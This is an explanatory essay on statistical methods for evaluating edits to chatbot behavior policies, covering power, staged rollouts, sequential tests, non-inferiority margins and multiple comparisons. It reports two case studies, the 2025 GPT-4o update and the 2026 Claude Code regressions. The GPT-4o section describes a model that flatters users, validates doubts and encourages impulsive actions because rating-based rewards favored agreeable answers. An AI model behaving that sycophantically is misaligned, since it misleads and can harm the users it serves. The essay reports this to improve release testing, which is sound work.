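A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect 7.7 million ratings, but those ratings may not help it judge a particular edit. The editor of the warning clause wanted fewer lectures. Suppose the new wording removes an unwanted lecture from 2 percent of rated responses, and each lecture had raised the chance of a thumbs-down from 2 to 4 percent. The overall thumbs-down rate then falls by 0.04 percentage points, which a test can detect with about 1.9 million ratings per group. The reviewers will correctly conclude that users like the new version better.

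The edit also removes a needed warning from one response in 1,000. The user who wants to fast while taking insulin asked for a plan and got one, so they have no reason to complain during the chat, and any harm comes later. If people who need warnings find them as annoying as everyone else does, removing those warnings will improve the ratings slightly more. Collecting more ratings would measure users' approval more precisely, but it would not detect the harm.

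The reviewers can keep the randomized groups and change the metric by picking out the conversations that call for a warning and having a judge determine whether the model gave one. To detect the drop from 80 to 78 percent, they would need about 6,500 of these conversations from each group with a perfect judge, or about 12,000 with a judge that has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity. Both figures are a tiny fraction of the number of ratings, and the new metric measures the behavior that the clause is about.

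A longer test helps when users' reactions change over time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of experts from 15 online platforms, where experiments typically last between three days and three months. These experts mostly wanted to predict later activity from early results, and they suggest that changes to a chatbot's system prompt may pose a similar problem. They generally agreed that an effect seldom reverses direction. In 200 Netflix tests, for example, the results at two weeks and two months supported the same launch decision 95 percent of the time.

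Reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content, which makes them relevant to behavior policies. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality controls, mainly by turning off its measures against clickbait and pages built to show advertisements. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years they were less active than other users. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but was higher than the comparison group's after three months.

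The experts caution that there is little systematic public evidence about such patterns. Their long-term measures are mostly business outcomes, such as the number of daily users. People may keep returning to a chatbot that harms them, so even a two-year test of daily use could favor the wrong version.

### Staged rollouts and withheld groups

Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in steps. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the new version goes to 1 percent of users on the first day, then to 5, 20, 50 and 100 percent on the following days. During the first four days, a control group of the same size keeps the old version. Software monitors the difference throughout, and the rollout continues unless the software detects a significant decline and alerts the developers.

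With the invented traffic from the rating example, the stages would have these minimum detectable effects if the developers tested once, at the end of the day:

| Day | Users with the new version | Ratings per group so far | Minimum detectable relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 million | 0.23 million | 5.8 percent |
| 2 | 40 million | 1.4 million | 2.4 percent |
| 3 | 160 million | 5.9 million | 1.1 percent |
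| 4 | 400 million | 17.4 million | 0.7 percent |

A staged rollout therefore protects people well against large failures but poorly against small ones. By the time developers can reliably detect a 1 percent change, half the users have the new version. Zhao and colleagues also describe a schedule based on power, in which developers choose the smallest decline they want to detect and complete the rollout only when the test has enough data to detect it.

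An average can also hide harm to a minority. Netflix tests new software on a small random share of users, as Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) explain in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. Among other things, it measures the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. An update could leave the average delay unchanged while making the longest delays longer, which would hurt people whose connections were already slow. Netflix therefore compares the whole distribution of delays between users with the new software and users with the old. A chatbot's developers have a similar reason to look separately at users in distress, whose ratings would barely affect the average.

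After the last stage, every user has the change, so there is no one left to compare with. Some companies therefore withhold a change from a small random group for months, which statisticians call a holdout. *SQR* (2018), an account of testing at LinkedIn, recommends holdouts only when the company has a clear question to answer, because most run for a long time and nobody learns anything from them. It suggests them for features that users take time to discover or get used to, and for large effects that may not last. Sigerson and colleagues value long experiments more highly, but note that companies often keep adding updates to one side of the comparison. The result then shows how the updates add up, but not the effect of any one of them.

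### Checking results before the test ends

The sample-size formula assumes that reviewers look at the results once, after all the planned data have been collected. But people watch a live test daily so they can quickly stop a harmful version or release a good one. Each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the versions are identical and a tester checks ten times at even intervals, stopping at the first difference above 1.96 standard errors, the false-alarm rate rises from 5 to about 19 percent. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, point out that a tester who never stops checking is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

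Sequential tests allow repeated checking. Johari and colleagues recommend one that updates a ratio as data arrive. The numerator is the probability of the data so far if there is an effect, averaged over a range of plausible effect sizes, and the denominator is the probability of the same data if there is no effect. The tester declares a difference if the ratio ever reaches 20.

When there is no effect, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler making fair bets. It starts at 1, and its expected value stays at 1 however long the test runs. The chance that it ever reaches the threshold of 20 is therefore at most one in 20, or 5 percent, no matter how often the tester looks.

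The same method gives a confidence interval that remains valid throughout the test. Zhao and colleagues write its half-width as:

√[V(V + τ)/τ × (−2 ln α + ln((V + τ)/V))]

V is the squared standard error of the difference, τ is the variance of the effect sizes that the tester considers plausible, and α is the false-alarm rate. When α is 5 percent, even the best choice of τ makes the half-width about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. For the 1 percent change in thumbs-down ratings, the reviewers might need up to 14.7 million ratings per group instead of 7.7 million. In return, they can stop a very bad update early. If an update doubled the thumbs-down rate, they would probably know after about 2,000 ratings per group.

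Commercial testing services have adopted such methods. In 2015, a platform with thousands of clients began using Johari and colleagues' version. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related one at Adobe. These methods prevent testers who check results early from mistaking chance for an effect, but they can't correct for a badly chosen metric.

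### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out its faulty GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company made no special announcement because it expected the update to be fairly subtle.

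The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

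The combined model's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behavior, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, though some of them were more worried about its tone and style. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy.

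OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers. It followed the numbers and released the model. It watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had decided the behavior was unacceptable. It then changed the system prompt and restored the earlier model.

The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, gives a less flattering account of that choice. It reports that the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was sycophantic, but management approved it to prioritize engagement. Lambert doubts that OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model and blames errors in training and evaluation. People who train model behavior at the leading companies told him that they weren't considering user retention. Both accounts can be right, since the people who train a model may have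 different priorities from those who approve it. In both, the reviewers gave favorable measurements more weight than the testers' judgment.

A larger user test would probably have strengthened the case for release, because the difference the test found wrongly favored the update. People may enjoy flattery and rate it well. The ratings were also a poor independent check, because OpenAI had used the same kind of ratings in training. A model that has learned to earn approval should do well on a test of approval whether or not it has improved in other ways.

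OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, expand its other offline evaluations, improve its A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Spec. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. A sycophancy evaluation should catch a repeat of this failure, but hands-on testing and early trials have a better chance of revealing a problem that nobody has identified yet.

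### The Claude Code changes of March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for programming with Claude. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the underlying models.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. Internal tests had shown slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic considered this a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

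On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the program keep deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The company fixed it on April 10.

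The length limit of April 16 is the closest parallel to the invented warning edit, because it was a short instruction in a system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write too much, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (the steps in which it runs a command or opens a file). The instruction also limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic released it with the new model after several weeks of internal testing showed no decline.

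While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. In one evaluation, the length limit caused a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20, four days after releasing it. The company attributes the harm to the instruction combined with other prompt changes.

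Complaints were slow to reveal what had gone wrong. Each change affected different users at different times, so the reports looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. A control group would have helped, because ordinary swings in complaints would have affected users with and without the changes. Some failures also never lead to complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a user who points out that people notice bad work while talking to the tool, but in automated work it may stay hidden until several tasks later.

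Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It continues to test the effect of each line by removing it, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Instructions intended for one model should reach only that model. More employees will use the exact version that the public gets. If a change could make Claude less intelligent, Anthropic will also use a still broader set of evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period" to watch the change before going further.

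Removing one line from the complete prompt is a good way to find harmful combinations, because it measures the line's effect alongside all the others. It can miss a problem that two lines each cause independently, since removing either one leaves the other in place. Testing many lines also produces false alarms. If a prompt had 100 harmless lines and Anthropic tested each at the 5 percent level, about five would appear to have an effect.

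### Why review missed the problems

Low power alone does not explain why the GPT-4o update and the Claude Code changes passed review. The table separates it from three other possible causes. Coverage is missing when no test includes the situation or behavior that goes wrong. A metric is wrong when it improves, or barely moves, while what matters gets worse. Changes interact when their combined effect differs from what one would expect from their separate effects.

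| Change | Missing coverage | Wrong metric | Interaction | Too little power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes, no release test for sycophancy | Yes, users' approval | Probably, between training changes | Not the main cause |
| Claude Code, lower effort | No | Yes, scores understated what users lost | No sign of it | No, tests detected the loss |
| Claude Code, idle sessions | Yes, few tests of resumed sessions | No | Yes, other experiments hid the bug | No |
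| Claude Code, length limit | Yes, too few kinds of evaluation | No | Yes, with other prompt changes | Possibly |

Separate tests of each change in the GPT-4o update missed the problem because the changes interacted. OpenAI also tested the combined model, so the interaction doesn't explain why the company released it. A sycophancy evaluation at that stage could have detected the problem, even without identifying which change had caused it. Testing every combination in advance is rarely practical, since ten adjustments form 45 pairs and more than a thousand possible combinations.

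Low power is most plausible as the explanation for the length limit, because the measured drop was small. Suppose Claude had completed 80 percent of tasks and the drop was three percentage points. By the rule of thumb for paired tests, detecting it would take about 1,400 tasks with one attempt each. A 500-task test has a minimum detectable effect of five points and would usually have missed it. Anthropic did not publish the sizes of its evaluations, so outsiders can't tell whether larger versions of the original tests would have detected the drop. Adding more tasks would not have helped if the tests covered only tasks on which short answers do no harm.

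The 3 percent finding came from one evaluation among several. If Anthropic ran 20 evaluations of a harmless instruction, the chance of a significant drop in at least one would be about 40 percent. If the errors are independent, two models would both show a significant drop in the same evaluation only about 1 percent of the time. The agreement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 therefore makes the result much more convincing.

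### Outside attempts to track a decline

Some users had already started testing Claude Code themselves. In January 2026 a site called MarginLab was running it once a day on 50 programming tasks and publishing the results. The site reported a statistically significant drop of about 4 percent over a month.

With a success rate of 58 percent, 50 tasks give a margin of error of about 14 points, so the daily results could reveal only a very large drop. A co-author of the programming test SWE-bench recommended using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. Five runs would reduce the margin of error for measuring change on those tasks to 2.5 points or less. MarginLab's operator agreed that the daily figures weren't very useful and said the existing test cost $100 to $150 a day at standard prices. At that rate, five runs of 300 tasks would cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day.

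Another critic objected that MarginLab seemed to treat its starting score as exact. That score also came from a limited number of tasks, so the margin of error should apply to the difference between the starting and later scores. If each score came from a separate sample of 50 tasks, that margin would be about 19 points. A month of daily tests provides 1,500 attempts and is much more informative, but only if the starting score is equally reliable.

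Anthropic did find a fault in Claude Code that month, which it had introduced on January 26 and removed on January 28. Two days of MarginLab's tests amount to 100 attempts, with a margin of about 10 points, so they would probably have missed a modest decline. Even a larger daily test would have missed the later bug in resumed sessions unless it included sessions that had been idle for an hour.

In April, BridgeMind, which runs the coding benchmark BridgeBench, made a more dramatic claim based on even less data. It announced that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on its hallucination test had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 percent in a week. Okoth (2026), in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’*, reported computer scientist Paul Calcraft's objection that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen only from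 87.6 to 85.4 percent, mostly because of a single invented answer. BridgeMind had not repeated the runs, so that answer could easily have been due to chance.

Stella Laurenzo used records of real work instead of a benchmark. She audited 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had begun to do less research before editing code. Okoth reports that the number of files it read for each edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0. According to InfoQ, these symptoms closely match the three causes that Anthropic identified.

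The dates fit less well, because Okoth describes a 67 percent fall in the depth of Claude's reasoning by late February, before Anthropic made the first of the three changes on March 4. Anthropic had introduced controls that let the model adjust how long it reasons, which might account for some of the earlier decline. A change in the work people gave Claude could also have contributed. The audit had no control group, so even its large number of tool calls doesn't rule that out.

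## What a result of "no significant difference" permits

Anthropic released its length limit for Claude Code after several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. People draw three conclusions from a result like that: the test detected no difference, any difference is smaller than some stated amount, or there is no difference. A nonsignificant result supports only the first, and the second requires a different kind of test. No statistical procedure can confirm the third, a difference of exactly zero, without measuring the whole population, as Harms and Lakens (2018) explain in *Making 'null effects' informative*. For a chatbot, that would be every conversation users will ever have.

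Medical researchers have often confused the first conclusion with the other two. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. That sample gave them a 5 percent chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile, if it existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95 percent confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

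Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five found a significant effect, but all 24 together showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22 percent. Doctors were slow to recognize the value of these drugs because most of the trials had been nonsignificant.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Miller gives an invented example in which one model scores 3.1 points below another on a programming test, with an interval for the difference from −7.2 to +1.0. Miller correctly calls this difference indistinguishable from noise. But a reader who concludes that the models are equally good at programming overlooks the possibility that the first could be about seven points worse.

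### Four tests and their hypotheses

A statistical test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with it. If they are, the tester rejects the assumption. Otherwise, the tester has learned only that the assumption might be true. The conclusions a test can support therefore depend on which null hypothesis it uses.

Let d be the new version's true compliance rate minus the old version's, so that a negative d means the new version is worse. Let M be the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that reviewers decide in advance to tolerate. Reviewers can run four tests on the same data:

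| Test | Null hypothesis | The tester rejects it if the 95 percent interval for d |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | d = 0 | excludes zero |
| Superiority | d ≤ 0 | lies entirely above zero |
| Non-inferiority | d ≤ −M | lies entirely above −M |
| Equivalence | d ≤ −M or d ≥ M | lies entirely between −M and M |

The last three rules come from the *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft by the European Union's drug regulator, the EMA. Each has a false-pass rate of at most 2.5 percent. For example, if the new version is worse by exactly M, it passes the non-inferiority test one time in 40.

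In *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) recommend a looser convention for equivalence. They use two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one to rule out a difference above the upper bound and one to rule out a difference below the lower bound. This gives the same answer as checking whether a 90 percent interval lies between the bounds. Because that interval is narrower than EMA's, a result can pass by their convention and fail by EMA's.

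The right test depends on the purpose of the edit. OpenAI's copy edits to the Model Spec are presumably meant to change nothing, so an equivalence test fits because a shift in either direction would be a surprise. The warning edit is meant to reduce lectures, so its reviewers need a superiority test on lectures and a non-inferiority test on needed warnings. EMA allows a trial to have several objectives like this if the researchers specify them in advance.

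### One result under several rules

Suppose the reviewers try the warning edit on a broad test of 596 prompts, with one answer per prompt from each version. Compliance falls from 87 to 86.5 percent, or three more failures. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the 95 percent interval for d runs from about −3.2 to +2.2. The p-value is 0.72, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were truly equal.

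| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No significant regression | Pass |
| Superiority | Fail |
| Non-inferiority, 2-point margin | Fail |
| Non-inferiority, 4-point margin | Pass |
| Equivalence, 2 points either way | Fail |
| Equivalence, 4 points either way | Pass |

The data support the claim that the new version is less than 4 points worse, but not the claim that it is less than 2 points worse, although that may well be true. With a 3-point equivalence range, the result would depend on which confidence interval is used. The 90 percent interval runs from −2.8 to +1.8 and passes, while the 95 percent interval fails.

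Some testers try to draw a stronger conclusion from a nonsignificant result by citing the test's power. They would argue that this test had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3.9-point drop and didn't detect one, so the true drop is probably smaller. Harms and Lakens no longer recommend this approach, because equivalence tests have replaced it. The power argument ignores the measured difference. If compliance had fallen by 2.5 points, the result would still have been nonsignificant and the power would have been the same, but the interval would have extended to a drop of 5.2 points.

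A rule that asks only for "no significant regression" also rewards small tests. The table shows how often each rule would approve an edit, using the same variance as before:

| Prompts | "No significant regression" approves a 2-point drop | 2-point margin approves a 2-point drop | 2-point margin approves an edit with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 percent | 2.5 percent | 9 percent |
| 596 | 69 percent | 2.5 percent | 31 percent |
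| 2,200 | 20 percent | 2.5 percent | 80 percent |
| 8,900 | under 0.1 percent | 2.5 percent | over 99.9 percent |

Under the first rule, a developer who wants a harmful edit approved benefits from testing it as little as possible. Under the non-inferiority rule, a small test makes approval unlikely even for a harmless edit, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one.

The number of prompts that larger test needs depends on the distance between the true effect and the margin. Reviewers can calculate it by using this distance in place of δ in the earlier sample-size formula. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that the new version is less than 1 point worse, they need about 8,900 prompts if the edit has no effect. If the edit lowers compliance by half a point, they need about 35,500, because the true effect is only half a point from the margin. If it raises compliance by half a point,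 3,900 are enough. An equivalence test with a range of 1 point either way needs about 11,900 prompts when there is no effect, because chance can push the result past either bound.

With a large enough test, a version can be significantly worse and still non-inferior. If the reviewers used 8,900 prompts and measured a drop of 0.9 points, the interval would run from −1.6 to −0.2, which excludes zero but stays within a 2-point margin. The FDA, the American drug regulator, includes the same situation among the examples in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). It would be honest to describe the edit as doing some harm, but no more than the reviewers had decided to accept.

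### How reviewers choose a margin

FDA chooses a margin in two steps. It first estimates the whole benefit of the existing treatment, because a new drug that loses all of it is no better than a placebo. It then decides how much of that benefit a new drug can acceptably lose. For the clot-dissolving drug reteplase, FDA started from earlier trials in which an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence limit of 2.1. It decided that a new drug must not lose more than half of the 2.1 points, which gave a margin of 1.05. A trial ruled out a loss that large, and reteplase went on sale.

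The first step has a close parallel for behavior policies. Suppose deleting the warning clause would lower the warning rate from 80 to 70 percent. The margin then has to be less than 10 points, or the test could approve a model that behaves as if the clause didn't exist. A developer could measure this drop by testing a version without the clause.

The second step is a value judgment. If a million conversations a week call for a warning, each percentage point of margin allows up to 10,000 more missing warnings a week. In exchange, some people are spared a lecture about something they already know. Reviewers can use statistics to calculate how many scenarios they need for a given margin, but not to decide how many avoided lectures justify one missing warning. A product manager who reads complaints about preachy answers and a doctor who treats people with diabetes could reasonably choose different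 margins. EMA recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, and warns against choosing a fraction of the benefit without considering what losing it would mean, since losing half of a large benefit can be serious.

The regulators differ somewhat on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. FDA may accept a wider margin if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. EMA doesn't let researchers use assumed advantages to justify a wider margin at the planning stage, although it will weigh proven ones in its final decision. EMA's position seems better suited to policy edits, because every editor expects some benefit from an edit.

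Reviewers must also choose the margin before they see the results. Someone who has already seen an interval ending at −3.2 can announce a margin of 3.5 and pass the edit. A subtler mistake is to choose whatever margin the available test can meet. With 596 prompts, an edit with no effect has an 80 percent chance of passing only if the margin is at least 3.9 points, so a developer with that test will be tempted to choose 4 points. EMA calls it bad practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size can't rule out a relevant loss, and it wants researchers to admit that they can't show what they hoped to.

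A four-point drop on a broad test can conceal the loss of an entire behavior. In the running example, 5 percent of the test's scenarios call for a warning. If the model stopped giving warnings, the warning rate would fall from 80 percent to zero and total compliance would fall by exactly 4 points. If the warning rate fell to about 15 percent and nothing else changed, the reviewers would on average see a drop of 3.2 points, which is the lower end of the measured interval. Reviewers who set a margin on the total score therefore also need separate margins for the behaviors that matter most.

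Rare harms also need their own margin. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a 1-point margin would permit a hundredfold increase. A relative margin makes more sense there, but ruling out a doubling takes about 157,000 conversations per version, even if the edit has no effect on the rate.

Each of these margins applies to a single edit. Reviewers who grant the same margin to one edit after another may approve a large total decline, which medical statisticians call bio-creep.

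### Tests that make versions look alike

Careless testing can make it easier for a drug to pass a non-inferiority trial, although it usually makes it harder to prove that a drug works. If patients forget to take their pills or doctors record the results badly, the two groups will look more alike than they should, and a worse drug may pass. The FDA and EMA therefore ask for evidence of assay sensitivity, a trial's ability to detect a difference if one exists. The FDA notes in its regulations that two drugs with similar results may both be effective or both be ineffective.

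An automated judge that makes many mistakes has the same effect. If a judge marks every answer as compliant, any edit will pass any margin. With the 90 percent judge from the earlier example, a true 2-point drop in the warning rate appears as 1.6 points, so to rule out that drop, reviewers must apply a margin of 1.6 points to the judge's scores. If they use 2 points instead, they tolerate a true drop of up to 2.5 points, or 3.3 with an 80 percent judge.

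In medicine, the best check on a trial's sensitivity is a third group of patients who receive a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial wasn't sensitive enough to provide evidence about the new drug. A placebo group is often unethical because it leaves sick people untreated. Offline tests of a behavior policy don't have this problem, so reviewers can run the version without the warning clause on the same scenarios as the other two. If the test doesn't detect a difference between that version and the old one, reviewers can learn nothing from a passing result for the edited version.

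### Significant results from weak tests

Gelman and Carlin (2014) show in *Beyond Power Calculations* that a significant result from a small test often can't be trusted either. The estimate can have the opposite sign from the true effect, or it can greatly exaggerate the effect's size.

To calculate how common these errors are, take a true effect of size D and a test with standard error s. If Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x, then:

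chance of a significant result with the right sign = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)

chance of a significant result with the wrong sign = Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

The two chances add up to the test's power. The wrong-sign rate is the second divided by the total.

Suppose the edit lowers compliance by 0.5 points and the standard error is 1.4. The chance of a significant result is 5.45 percent in the correct direction and 1.02 percent in the wrong one, so the power is about 6.5 percent, and about one significant result in six has the wrong sign. A difference must reach about 2.74 points to be significant, so every significant estimate is at least 5.5 times the size of the true effect, and the average is 6.6 times.

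If a developer tested 1,000 edits like this one, about 65 would produce significant results. About 55 of those would correctly show a decline but greatly overstate its size. The other ten would appear to be improvements of about 3 points. A developer who released only edits with significant gains would release just those ten harmful edits.

For smaller effects, a significant result is almost as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one. Under the earlier assumptions, the warning edit lowers total compliance by only 0.1 points, so 42 percent of significant results would have the wrong sign. With 80 percent power, significant results exaggerate the effect by only 12 percent on average, and about one in a million has the wrong sign. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem below 50 percent power, and wrong signs below 10 percent.

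One of their examples is a published claim, based on a survey of 2,972 people, that attractive parents have more daughters. Among the most attractive parents, 56 percent of first children were girls, compared with 48 percent among the others, a statistically significant difference. But known influences on the sex ratio rarely change it by more than a percentage point or two. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant estimate from a survey of that size would have the wrong sign about 40 percent of the time and be about 25 times too large on average.

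Weak tests have been common in language research too. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) concluded that the most common design for studies with human raters was too small to detect the small differences between models that researchers often looked for.

Not everyone finds these two error rates useful. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that researchers should instead test against a minimum effect that matters and report the smallest difference that could have reached significance. For the 596-prompt test, that difference is 2.7 points, and comparing it with a plausible effect of half a point is enough to show the problem. Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors*, wrote that he wouldn't usually use these tools himself because he doesn't like to summarize data by statistical significance.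 These objections concern how best to describe the weakness of small tests, and they don't make a significant result from such a test more trustworthy. Reviewers who get one should repeat the test on new prompts before they act on it.

### Testing many clauses at once

Since a total score can hide the loss of one behavior, reviewers may want a separate result for each clause. OpenAI's Model Spec Evals cover 225 clauses. If each had enough prompts for its own test at the 5 percent level, and nothing had changed, about 11 would still show a significant difference by chance, and about half of those would look like regressions.

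The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 225 clauses, each p-value has to be below 0.05/225, or 0.00022, so a difference has to reach 3.69 standard errors instead of 1.96. To keep 80 percent power, each clause needs (3.69 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 2.6, times as many prompts. Detecting a 10-point drop in any one clause would take about 232 prompts per clause instead of 89, or about 52,000 in total.

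Model Spec Evals have two or three prompts per clause. An exact sign test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach significance at the 5 percent level, and 14 to satisfy the Bonferroni correction. With one answer per prompt, the difference on a clause therefore couldn't be significant even if the old version always complied and the new version never did.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusion, as it did in *Memory Canonicalization* (Vadnere and Lonarkar, 2026). Vadnere and Lonarkar rewrote notes that a chatbot might store about its users in a more explicit form, then tested whether different models interpreted the same note in the same way. Across 176 notes, the models agreed more about the emotions in the rewritten versions (p = 0.010). But this was one of six comparisons, so the result missed the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083.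 It also failed two less strict corrections. They therefore described the result as exploratory and called for a larger, preregistered study.

One of those less strict methods, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, is well suited to screening clauses. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The tester sorts the 225 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/225, where k is its position in the list, and flags everything up to that point. If the procedure flags 20 clauses, about one is likely to be a false alarm, which is a reasonable burden for people who can then read the answers.

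Correcting for multiple comparisons makes harm harder to detect. If the reviewers apply the Bonferroni correction without adding prompts, the power of a clause test that had 80 percent power falls to 19 percent. Under a rule of "no significant regression", this loss of power makes harmful edits easier to approve, and a developer could make approval even easier by adding irrelevant clauses to the list.

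With non-inferiority tests, by contrast, the reviewers don't need to correct for multiple comparisons if a version has to pass on every clause. A version that is unacceptably worse on even one clause has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing that clause's test. But a harmless edit has 225 chances to fail by bad luck. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing every test, the reviewers need about 3.3 times as many prompts per clause as for a single test.

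Reviewers could do less testing by deciding in advance which few clauses the edit might affect. They would test the warning clause separately, with no correction. They would screen the other 224 at the ordinary 5 percent level and retest any clause that showed a significant difference, using new prompts. Of about 11 false positives, only 0.3 on average would recur in the same direction. However, a real effect would also have to show up in both tests, which would happen 64 percent of the time if each test has 80 percent power.

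### The probability of harm

None of the tests so far gives the probability that the edit does serious harm, which is what reviewers are most likely to ask about. The confidence interval doesn't give it either. With a measured drop of 0.5 points and a standard error of 1.4, 36 percent of a normal curve centered on the estimate lies beyond a 1-point drop, but that doesn't mean there is a 36 percent chance that the true drop exceeds 1 point. Gelman and Carlin found this mistake in an article meant to explain p-values to doctors. The curve describes how estimates vary around the true value, and turning it into probabilities for the true value requires a further assumption.

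Bayesian statistics makes that assumption explicit. Before the test, the reviewers write down a prior, a probability distribution for the true effect based on what they already know. After the test, Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, which is the updated distribution. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the test gives an estimate x with standard error s, then the posterior is also normal:

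posterior mean = (m/τ² + x/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/τ² + 1/s²)

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with more weight on whichever is more precise. The reviewers can use the posterior to calculate the probability that the true drop is larger than any threshold they choose. The 36 percent figure is correct only for someone whose prior treats every possible effect as equally likely, including a 50-point drop from a three-word edit.

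Suppose three reviewers have different priors for the warning edit. The first is confident that small edits have small effects, and uses a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The second is unsure and uses a standard deviation of 2. The third has seen similar edits cause trouble and expects a 1-point drop, with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the probability that each would give to a drop of more than 1 point, assuming that either test measures a drop of 0.5 points:

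| Reviewer | Before the test | After 596 prompts | After 8,900 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2.3 percent | 2.3 percent | 1 percent |
| Unsure | 31 percent | 28 percent | 7 percent |
| Worried | 50 percent | 42 percent | 9 percent |

After 596 prompts, all three reviewers hold almost the same beliefs as before. This illustrates the main objection to the Bayesian approach, which is that the prior determines the conclusion when the data are weak. If the rule were to approve an edit only when the probability of a drop larger than 1 point is below 5 percent, the confident reviewer would approve this edit without running a test, and the other two would reject it after seeing the results of the 596-prompt test. With 8,900 prompts, their estimates are much closer together.

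A defender of the method can reply that the other approaches also require judgment, in setting the margin and choosing the null hypothesis. The Bayesian calculation at least shows how much the test contributed, which here was almost nothing. The phrase "no significant difference" would have hidden that. Reviewers can also report results under several priors, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

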